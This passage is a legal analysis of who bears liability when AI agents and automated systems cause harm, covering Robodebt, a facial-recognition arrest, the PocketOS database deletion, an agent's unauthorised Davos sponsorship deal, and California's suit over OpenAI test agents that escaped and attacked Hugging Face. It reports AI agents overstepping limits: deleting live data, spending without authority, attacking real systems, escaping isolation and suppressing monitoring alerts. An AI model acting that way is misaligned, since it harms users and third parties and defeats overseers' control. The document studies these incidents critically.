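Deanna Amato challenged one of these debts in the Federal Court after the government seized her tax refund to pay it. In November 2019, with the government's agreement, the court declared the demand invalid because averaged income was not enough for an official to conclude that she owed the money. In 2020 the government promised refunds and settled a class action. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement, which added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds. By his account, the government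 had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

Murphy thought it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits have irregular earnings. But on the evidence he had, he saw a massive blunder rather than deliberate wrongdoing. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, later obtained much more evidence about what officials knew. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

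Holmes found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. Officials warned Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the law would need changing, but the proposal he took to cabinet left this out. Holmes concluded that he had allowed cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the warning had disappeared. Morrison rejected the finding. Robodebt therefore involved failures to inquire into both people's earnings and the scheme's legality.

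The new evidence also led the class action's lawyers to challenge the 2021 settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. The victims had first settled for less than a quarter of that amount, when the government still held most of the evidence of what it had known.

### A face match in Detroit

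In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. They held him for about 30 hours. The case against him began when facial-recognition software compared a blurry image from the shop's security camera with a large collection of photographs. An old driving-licence photo of Williams ranked ninth on the resulting list of possible matches.

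The software could only compare faces. It had no information about where Williams had been on the day of the theft, which the police could have looked into before seeking a warrant. Instead, they showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video, and she picked Williams.

The contractor's comparison added very little evidence, though it looked like a second piece. Facial-recognition software is good at finding people who resemble the image, so a person comparing the same image with the same photograph is likely to make the same mistake. Similarly, a colleague's approval of a deletion adds little if the colleague has seen only the volume's misleading name.

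Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Williams sued. In a June 2024 settlement, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial-recognition result. Police also may not arrest someone based on a photo line-up that follows directly from such a result unless they have independent evidence linking that person to the crime. The city agreed to review its cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain arrest warrants, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the police had been at fault, but few other cases have produced such precise rules about what someone must find out before acting on a machine's output.

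### Whether a software vendor can be the employer's legal agent

*Mobley v. Workday* may determine whether a vendor of screening software is legally responsible for how the software treats job applicants. The vendor can compare results across thousands of employers, while each employer sees only the results for its own applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that its screening tools discriminated against him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies the claims.

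American employment discrimination laws apply mainly to employers, but also to their agents in the legal sense. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case against Workday continue on the theory that the company was such an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. In May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of applicants across the country. She did not decide in either ruling whether Workday's tools discriminate.

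### How much weight the outcomes can bear

In the five disputes that have produced an outcome, the loss or the order fell on an organisation that had the missing information or could have obtained it fairly easily. None of the decisions excused that organisation on the ground that the person it harmed could have checked. B2C2 won in *Quoine* even though its program also acted without the missing information, so the case does not support a general rule against software acting that way. Quoine lost because its own mistake had caused the information gap and its contract gave it no right to undo the trades.

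These outcomes are weak evidence of what negligence law requires. *Quoine* is a contract case, the Munich ruling did not depend on fault, and the Amato orders concerned the limits of the government's legal powers. The Robodebt compensation and the Detroit reforms came from settlements. Only *Moffatt* found a company careless, and it is the least authoritative of these decisions.

The missing facts were also unusually easy to find. Air Canada had its own fare policy, Google had the pages its summary was based on, and the Australian government could have asked for payslips. None of these defendants could plausibly argue that checking was not worth the effort, so no court had to consider that defence.

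## Who bears the loss when a software agent acts without checking?

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. PocketOS was the deployer. The agent was Cursor, which is made by Anysphere and was running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted the database. Together, the four companies had all the information needed to prevent the loss.

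### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post from the weekend of the outage. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. This required an access token, which works much like a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task.

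PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but anyone holding it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command to delete a volume, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. In nine seconds, the command deleted the live database stored on the volume, along with the backups.

PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

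When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a statement only looks like a confession, because models generate text from patterns and tend to please the user. A log of the agent's commands would be much better evidence of what it checked.

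The PocketOS agent had less excuse than the one in the salon example, since nobody had asked it to free up space or delete anything. Its instructions also prohibited destructive or irreversible "git" commands, which change a project's code history, unless the user requested them. The wording did not cover deleting a volume, but any sensible reader would have seen that the same concern applied.

### Who had the missing facts

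| Missing fact | Who had it | Cheapest way to supply or obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| The volume held live data | PocketOS | The agent could have looked it up or asked an engineer |
| The token could delete volumes | Railway | A warning on the page where customers create tokens |
| A direct command deleted a volume at once, with no undo | Railway, which disclosed it in its documentation | A warning before deletion, or reading the documentation |
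| Deleting a volume also removed its backups | Railway, which disclosed it in its documentation | Reading the documentation |
| The agent sometimes took destructive steps against instructions | Anysphere, and probably Anthropic | Testing the agent and telling customers the results |

Railway looks most open to blame over the token. Crane says that PocketOS would never have stored it had anyone warned that it could delete volumes, and that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes the second point, saying that customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Each customer had to discover the danger alone because Railway didn't include a one-sentence warning on the page where customers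 create tokens, which would have reached all of them.

Railway had also built the safeguard that PocketOS needed, but it covered only deletions made through Railway's website. Customers had 48 hours to undo those, while a direct command deleted a volume immediately. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's support forum, another customer reported deleting the wrong live volume with the same command on 13 April. A Railway employee confirmed in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The customer seems to have been fixing a fault by hand, so the missing delay was dangerous even without AI agents. If the report reached Railway promptly, the company had a fresh warning more than a week before PocketOS lost its data.

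PocketOS also made mistakes. It left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. A court would probably reduce any award because of these mistakes. Crane responds that PocketOS had paid for the best model available, written explicit safety rules and used the agent much as the vendors recommend.

Anysphere's documentation described "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from destroying live systems. According to Crane, a Cursor employee had also acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite an instruction to run nothing. Anysphere would therefore struggle to argue that it could not have known of the risk. Anthropic was further from the event. It could measure how readily its model takes destructive steps, but it could not know what PocketOS stored or what the token allowed.

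Railway recovered the data by 27 April. Abdelwahab explained that the command had made the backups look unavailable, and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had still been unable to tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so PocketOS and its customers spent the weekend rebuilding records that still existed, which only Railway could have prevented.

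Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands and promised to make the token page clearer. In *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Tom's Hardware said it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, mainly blamed Railway and Cursor and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for later.

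American courts generally do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove earlier fault, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. PocketOS would hardly need the later repair as evidence. The delay on Railway's website already showed that an undo period was practical, which would be strong evidence of a feasible alternative design in a product liability claim.

### What a legal agent may agree to

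In another case from 2026, an agent pursued its user's goal by a means he had not approved. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

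If a human assistant had made this deal, agency law would determine whether Heyneman had to honour it as the principal, the person for whom a legal agent acts. A legal agent has actual authority to do whatever he or she reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. A legal agent's reasonable misunderstanding can therefore bind the principal.

Suppose Heyneman had asked a human assistant to get him a speaking slot, and the assistant had accepted one with a 300-franc registration fee. Heyneman had privately meant to spend nothing. He would probably owe the 300 francs, because the assistant's reading was reasonable and Heyneman could have mentioned his budget in a few words. But few people would take the same request as permission to spend 24,000 francs. An assistant who was unsure could have waited a few hours for Heyneman to wake up, which is a minor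 delay when so much money is at stake.

Even if the assistant had no actual authority, the deal could still bind Heyneman through apparent authority. The businessman would have to show that Heyneman's own words or conduct, and not just the assistant's assurances, had led him to reasonably believe that the assistant could make such deals. If he could not show this, he could usually sue the assistant for claiming authority the assistant lacked. When the assistant is software, he cannot bring that last claim, because there is no person to sue.

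Agency law does not apply directly to AI agents, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it (quoted in Kolt, 2026, *Governing AI Agents*). Kolt still thinks agency law and the related economic theory identify the right problems. Like human agents, AI agents may have information their principals lack, exercise discretion, and raise doubts about whose interests they serve.

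Kolt imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user has not said which platforms are acceptable, which methods are off limits or when the agent should come back and ask. The law of authority has long dealt with gaps like these, but it is less useful for controlling software agents. People control human legal agents through incentives, supervision and the threat of legal action. Kolt argues that these may not work on software that operates at enormous speed and scale and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

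The usual alternative, treating the software as the user's instrument, could leave the user worse off. A legal agent's unreasonable promise does not bind the principal unless there is apparent authority, but a person who makes an offer through a machine may be bound by whatever it sends, at least if the other side had no reason to suspect a mistake. In *Quoine*, the Singapore courts upheld trades that nobody at either company knew were happening. American federal law accepts contracts made by automated programs, but only if the program's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind, which leaves Heyneman's question open. Swiss law might well have governed his deal anyway.

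Yao also protects the user, but does so by comparing the agent to an independent contractor, who chooses how to achieve the client's goal. Clients are generally not liable for their contractors' wrongs. Yao concludes that a general request to arrange access to Davos should not authorise a five-figure payment. The developer or deployer may be liable if it gave the agent no spending limit or confirmation step. A user who knowingly granted blanket authority to pay would share the fault.

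The conclusion is sensible, but the contractor rule mostly concerns injuries to other people, not whether a promise is binding. A lawyer can be an independent contractor and still agree to a settlement that binds the client. The ordinary test of actual authority leads more directly to Yao's result, because nobody could reasonably have believed that Heyneman wanted to spend that much.

The same test distinguishes what an agent is able to do from what it has authority to do. A contractor who finds a master key in a drawer does not gain permission to clear out the building. The PocketOS token worked, but nothing PocketOS had said or done suggested that the agent should use it for a deletion. This would help PocketOS in a dispute with Anysphere, but much less in one with Railway, whose system received a valid token just as it would have from one of PocketOS's own scripts.

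### Whether better information would have changed the outcome

So far, the missing information has mattered because a careful agent would have acted differently if it had known the truth. Two investigations in 2026 suggest that only some models would have acted differently.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four occasions when its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Attacking a simulated target harms nobody, so one could argue that the models acted reasonably on what they had been told.

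Anthropic did not accept this. It judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what the developer wanted, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In the Restatement's terms, a person in their position would have had "reason to know" that the surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

That does not excuse whoever set up the tests. They could have checked beforehand whether the systems were connected to the internet, and they gave the models a false description of the situation. A company can hardly rely on its agent to notice when the company has given it false information.

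At least one model, Anthropic's newest internal one, stopped on its own once it concluded that the target was real, and so did no further harm, according to the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a more worrying result. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the attack rate, the institute reported that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

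Missing information therefore probably did not cause the attacks in the replay, just as the bargee's absence did not cause the collision damage to the *Anna C*. A developer could not defend the attacks by arguing that the model lacked the facts, and giving such a model more information would not be an adequate precaution. Its developer would have to change how it behaves, and its deployer would have to restrict what it can access.

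The replay is limited evidence because the model may not have believed the statement about its target, which it could not independently confirm. The original test also ran without some of the usual safeguards, so the attack rate is a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may partly have been responding to the test. California has sued OpenAI over a comparable break-in by its agents, which courts may soon have to consider.

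### What the contracts leave to recover

Even a customer who could prove carelessness might recover very little, because software companies limit their liability by contract. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, as posted in September 2026, customers who let the agent run code without reviewing it accept all the risks, expressly including data loss. The terms exclude lost profits and cap Anysphere's total liability at the greater of six months' fees or $100. If a company has negotiated a separate agreement, that agreement applies instead.

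Crane does not say whether PocketOS had turned on automatic execution. But Anysphere had begun shifting the risk to users well before the deletion. Schneider (2025) noted in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that a June 2025 change made users bear all the risks of using the AI's suggestions.

Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) is similar, although PocketOS may have been on different terms. It makes customers responsible for everything done through the access Railway gives them and for keeping their own backups. It excludes compensation for lost data and revenue, and caps all other compensation at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. The cap applies to negligence claims as well as contract claims.

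Suppose a company in PocketOS's position paid $60 a month for the agent and $400 a month for hosting, and the deletion cost it $200,000. The two caps would come to $360 and $4,800. Even if the company recovered both in full, it would bear about 97% of the loss. It might recover less, since the contracts exclude most of what a deletion costs.

Railway's limits do not apply to gross negligence, which in California means roughly an extreme departure from ordinary care. A customer could argue that letting one command erase a live database and its backups meets that standard, especially if Railway had heard about the problem days earlier. Railway would reply that its documentation disclosed that deletion was permanent and affected backups. That would be a fairly good answer, even if few customers had read the relevant pages. A short warning in the documentation might therefore give Railway strong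 protection in court even if it prevented few deletions.

Companies do rely on these terms. In *Critical Windows Data-Loss Incident* (2026), a post on Cursor's forum, a customer reports that the agent wiped most of a separate 1-terabyte drive in August 2026 while working on something else. The customer says that Anysphere's response relied partly on its liability limits and came before any technical explanation of the deletion. The customer was still asking which command the agent had run, and was considering arbitration. This is only the customer's side, and Anysphere's public reply just invited the customer to get in touch. But if the account is accurate, the cap also makes it harder for the customer to find out what happened, because few people will pay for a long arbitration to recover a few hundred dollars.

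Other companies are rewriting their contracts to account for agents. The hosting company Vercel, for example, announced in *Updates to legal terms* that it had revised its terms to clarify who is responsible when AI acts on a customer's account, whether the AI is Vercel's own or a tool the customer has connected.

### Why the rental firms may have no one else to sue

The car-rental firms had no contract with Railway or Anysphere, so the caps would not bind them. But like the salons, they would face the economic loss rule, which usually bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. Courts defend the rule by arguing that financial losses can spread almost without limit and that businesses can agree in advance, by contract, who will bear them.

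California allows some exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), its Supreme Court let a restaurant sue its landlord's contractor for business lost because of slow work on the heating and air conditioning. The contractor was working on that particular restaurant and could easily foresee the effect of a delay. But in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the court rejected claims from local businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak drove residents away.

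The rental firms are probably more like the businesses near the gas leak. Railway hosts many companies' data and may never have heard of PocketOS's customers. The firms could argue that deleting their records damaged their property, but American courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property in such claims.

The rental firms did have a contract with PocketOS, and could claim from it if that contract allowed. PocketOS could then try to pass the cost on to Railway and Anysphere, but the caps would limit how much it could recover. The rental firms and PocketOS would therefore bear most of the loss, although Railway could have prevented it with a warning or a 48-hour delay. If a rental firm did somehow win a negligence claim against Railway, the enterprise agreement might let Railway recover the money from PocketOS, provided PocketOS's own negligence had led to the claim.

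## Can harm be foreseeable when the agent's particular action was not?

Nobody at Anysphere could have predicted that its agent would find a stray token at PocketOS and use it to delete that company's live database. But it was easy to predict that a coding agent able to run commands would sometimes destroy a customer's data. A negligence claim can succeed or fail depending on which of these descriptions of the same event the court adopts.

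### Where foreseeability enters a negligence claim

A judge may consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty of care. A jury then considers it when deciding whether the defendant breached that duty, because a reasonable person takes precautions only against accidents they could anticipate. Foreseeability also limits the scope of liability, which American lawyers often call proximate cause. A careless defendant is liable only for the kinds of harm whose risk made its conduct careless.

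If the booking firm carelessly let its agent delete volumes, lost bookings are clearly within that scope. Suppose instead that the deletion set off an unknown electrical fault in the data centre, which burned a technician. The firm's carelessness caused the burn, but the danger of fire was not a reason to be careful about deletions, so the firm would probably not be liable.

Courts want less detail for duty than for the other elements. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), a lorry driver had stopped beside a California freeway for a snack, and a motorist veered off the road into the lorry and died. The state's Supreme Court asked whether that general category of careless conduct was likely enough to cause that general kind of harm. The grocery company therefore owed a duty of care, although nobody could have foreseen that this particular man would leave the road at that spot. (The jury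 had put only 10% of the responsibility on the lorry driver.)

### The same accident described two ways

Whether harm counts as foreseeable can depend on how it is described, as the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) shows. Workmen in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A lamp fell in while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. Although nobody could have expected an explosion, the House of Lords held that the foreseeable risk of a child burning himself on a lamp was enough for liability.

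In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), an asbestos-cement cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals. People knew that this might cause a splash, but not that the heat would change the cover chemically and, a minute or two later, throw the liquid over a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different danger from a splash, and the employer was not liable.

The two decisions are hard to reconcile, but one difference is what anyone could have known before the accident. The lamps were a familiar danger, though they injured the boy in an unusual way, whereas the reaction in the vat was unknown until tests after the accident revealed it. The salon case is closer to *Hughes* because deleting the wrong thing is a very familiar danger, even if a misleading name is an unusual cause.

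Any accident can look unforeseeable if the defendant describes it in enough detail, or foreseeable if the claimant says only that "software might cause harm". A sensible description includes only the details that would have changed what a careful company did. A confirmation gate stops a wrong deletion whether the cause is a misleading name, an outdated document or a planted note, so the developer did not have to foresee the particular cause. If the only useful precaution would have addressed one unusual cause, the claimant should have to show that someone could have anticipated that cause.

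A company with many customers can be almost certain of a type of accident without being able to predict a single instance. Suppose again that one deletion in 2,000 removes something still in use, and that the developer's customers make 10,000 deletions a month. Any particular deletion has a 0.05% chance of being wrong, but the chance of at least one wrong deletion that month is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%.

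That does not make the developer negligent, because it might have added every worthwhile check and still expect a few wrong deletions. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from agents.

### Selbst on errors that users cannot see

The people who use AI may be in a much worse position to foresee harm than the companies that build it. *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2020), examines tools that make recommendations for a person to act on. A hospital buys a diagnostic tool partly because it finds patterns that doctors miss. When the tool gives a surprising answer, the doctor often cannot tell whether it has found such a pattern or made a mistake. The doctor cannot solve this by always overruling surprising answers, since that would make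 the tool useless, or by always accepting them, since that would let its mistakes through.

Selbst thinks it is almost a tautology that users cannot foresee the errors of a tool they bought to go beyond their own understanding. The foreseeability requirement normally protects people from liability for occasional freak results. If most errors become unforeseeable, he argues, negligence law stops working. AI might reduce total injuries while leaving the people it still injures with no claim. He does not want to hold the manufacturer liable in every case, because professionals could then escape their duty of care by "buying a fancier computer". At a minimum, he thinks, legislation would have to require AI that people can interpret and inspect.

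Selbst's argument applies only partly to the salon case, because the wrong deletion was not beyond human understanding. Any engineer who looked at the connected services would have seen that the volume was live. The argument applies better to an agent that reschedules thousands of deliveries at once for reasons no dispatcher can follow. Selbst also points to the limits of human attention, which matter in both cases. An engineer who has to approve 300 commands a day will not examine each one properly, however simple.

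### Abungu on unpredictability as a choice

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects developers to argue that an injury was unforeseeable because the chain of events was new or obscure. In one of his examples, a home-control agent turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. The developer could truthfully say that nobody had programmed or predicted that action.

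Abungu replies that the unpredictability comes from what he calls "abstraction choices". Developers often prefer accuracy and efficiency to behaviour that people can interpret and predict, and they deliberately give up direct control so that agents can work alone. He thinks it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

His reform concerns only personal injury in the United States, and mainly the states where judges still rely heavily on foreseeability to decide duty. He would have those judges accept as a general matter that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Breach and proximate cause would still depend on the facts, so a developer that had taken reasonable care would still win. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil would instead change the proximate-cause stage, where courts would ask whether the developer could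 have anticipated the general risk. Herbosch similarly thinks that a foreseeable category of harm is enough.

Abungu probably overstates how much choice developers have about opacity, since nobody has yet shown how to build an equally capable agent whose reasoning people can fully inspect. But developers and deployers do choose what an opaque agent may do without approval, and that choice is enough to support most of his argument. A company that cannot predict its agent's next action has all the more reason to limit its access to anything dangerous.

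Selbst and Abungu disagree less than they seem to, because they write about parties with different information. The doctor sees one surprising recommendation, while the developer can measure errors across thousands of cases.

### The first incident and the tenth

Negligence standards normally become stricter as people gain experience with a technology. The earlier example can show how this could work for agents. A wrong deletion costs $20,000, a lookup costs $1 and human approval costs $25, and we assume that either check catches 95% of mistakes.

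If an agent has made 5,000 deletions without an incident, its true error rate could easily be as high as about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, the lookup would save about $11 per deletion. The clean record is therefore a poor excuse for leaving out the lookup, particularly since human engineers had been deleting the wrong things for decades before agents existed. After one incident, the best estimate of the rate is 1 in 5,000 and a check saves about $3.80 per deletion, so the lookup is clearly worthwhile but human approval is not. After ten incidents in 5,000 deletions, the estimate is 1 in 500 and a check saves about $38. A developer or deployer would then need a good reason not to have someone approve each deletion, unless the lookup was already catching most of the mistakes.

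The first victim therefore has a reasonable claim over the missing lookup but probably not over the missing approval. This result is more useful than a yes-or-no answer on whether the harm was foreseeable, because a company should foresee how probable a harm is, and different probabilities justify different precautions.

If ten firms each have one similar incident, each may think its own is the first, and only the developer sees the pattern. Selbst lists corporate secrecy among the reasons why legal standards may not keep up with AI, along with the speed of development and the variety of settings where people use it. Speed is a problem because a developer can say that the first nine incidents involved an older model. That answer is weak if the new model has the same permissions and nobody has tested whether it makes the same mistake.

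### What California's AB 316 bars

California's AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants from pleading that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In the salon case, this would apply to both the developer and the booking firm.

Either company could still contest causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else shares the fault. The salons would have to prove duty, breach and the other elements of their claim. AB 316 does not impose liability on anyone who took reasonable care.

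Under AB 316, a developer may not argue that "the agent did this on its own", but it may argue that "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do this". The same evidence might support both arguments, so much depends on how courts separate them. If courts describe the harm in great detail, defendants will recover most of the old defence by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. If courts instead ask whether an agent with these permissions might destroy data, the law will have a real effect. It is less than a year old, and courts have not settled this question.

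### The FTC chairman's view

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces federal consumer-protection law, has also rejected the idea that an agent's independence excuses the company behind it. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), he said that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that Ferguson thinks companies describe agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability. Ferguson said on 25 September 2026 that if a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?"

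His example avoids the hard case because, unlike a hammer, the agent at PocketOS made a deletion nobody had told it to make. The comparison is too simple, but his conclusion still holds because the company chose the tool and decided what it could access.

Ferguson does not think new laws are needed yet. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he objected to punishing a developer for what its customers might do with a general-purpose tool. His dissent is consistent with his view of agents, since a company whose own agent breaks into a system cannot blame a dishonest customer. The FTC is now investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR. The salons cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, and any penalties would do little for them.

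Other laws require more than foreseeability. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. The main federal statute, for example, applies to a person who accesses a computer intentionally. A company can foresee that its agents might break into a system but not intend for them to do it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing experimental models in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, left out safeguards it uses in its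 public products, and tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

The harm could be foreseeable even if OpenAI had no reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face in particular. The state describes the danger as experimental agents escaping and attacking somebody. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. If the state can prove the earlier signs, this defense will not help much, because the law also considers what OpenAI should have known.

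The complaint says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The dates will matter a great deal, because only incidents that OpenAI knew about before the July attack help to show that the attack was foreseeable. The lack of disclosure also matters, because companies like Hugging Face could not prepare for a danger they had not heard about.

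OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. The first argument could hurt OpenAI in court, because a problem that every major lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable, and *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that a failing shared by a whole industry is a weak excuse. The later safeguards are weak evidence of what was reasonable in July.

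The suit tests negligence law only indirectly, because the state does not plead negligence. It sues under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The state seeks court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $3.5 million. Counting every user whom OpenAI allegedly misled would produce a far larger total. A public-interest nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in California over the attack, alleging that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging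 Face, Suit Says*.

### How a court can establish what an agent knew

To judge whether someone should have prevented an agent's action, a court needs to know what information the agent had. An agent's model works from its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier steps, all of which it receives as text. It acts through tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as list storage volumes or delete one. If the deployer has recorded all of this, an expert can work out where the missing fact was.

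| Where the fact was | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| In text the agent had received | Instructions, opened files and results of tool calls | The agent had the fact and failed to act on it |
| Within the agent's reach | Its permissions, available tools and the state of the system at the time | A check would have found the fact |
| Known only to a company | Staff messages, test results and incident reports | The company should perhaps have passed the fact on |

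This shows whether to look for the fault in the agent's design, its permissions or what the firm told it. It does not determine who is liable, because the agent is not a defendant.

A log cannot show which of the recorded facts influenced the action. A warning on page 400 of a file that the agent opened might have had no effect. Experts can test whether a fact mattered by replaying the case many times and changing only that fact, such as the volume's name. They can also count how often the agent looks up the connected services. If it does so in 190 of 200 replays, the deletion was an unusual lapse, though one lapse in 20 is still far too many for permanent deletions. If it does so in only 10, the salons have good evidence of a design defect. Both tests require the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

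Asking the agent why it acted is much less reliable, because its answer may have little to do with what produced the action. The PocketOS agent's apparent confession was weak evidence for the same reason. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but a newer model's explanation also needs checking against the log. Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is somewhat better evidence, because hindsight cannot have shaped it, though it may also be incomplete.

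Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need logs that nobody can alter. These would show who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. The agent must not be able to alter them either. Boone reports that in the autumn OpenAI found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

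The records are also likely to be spread among several companies. The deployer may have the tool calls, the hosting company the server records, and the developer the model and its test results. Claimants in American courts can demand documents from all of them, and European courts can order disclosure in product liability cases, but getting useful records may take a long fight. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

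## Can an AI agent itself be held to a standard of reasonable conduct?

Once a court has a log of the information an agent had, it could judge the agent's conduct much as it would judge an employee's. It could ask whether a reasonable engineer with access to the same files would have deleted the volume. Nobody could sue the agent, so the answer would only help decide whether a company behind it has to pay. Some legal scholars would make this comparison the main test, while others think it distracts from what the companies did.

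### Abbott's reasonable computer

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) compares three accidents. In the first, a crane operator misjudges where to set down a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by. In the second, a flawed crane tips over in normal use. In the third, a computer operating a crane makes the same mistake as the human operator. Courts would judge the human operator under negligence law and hold the manufacturer strictly liable for the crane that tipped over. Abbott says they would also treat the computer's mistake as a product defect, even though it is more like the operator's mistake because the computer was doing a person's job.

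He would let the manufacturer move from strict liability to negligence, but only after it proves that its system is safer on average than a person. The court would then decide whether the computer's act was careless, rather than whether the manufacturer had designed it carelessly. If the manufacturer had predicted one death per 200 million miles and the claimants showed that its cars were causing one per 50 million, strict liability would apply again. The manufacturer and the rest of the supply chain would pay any damages.

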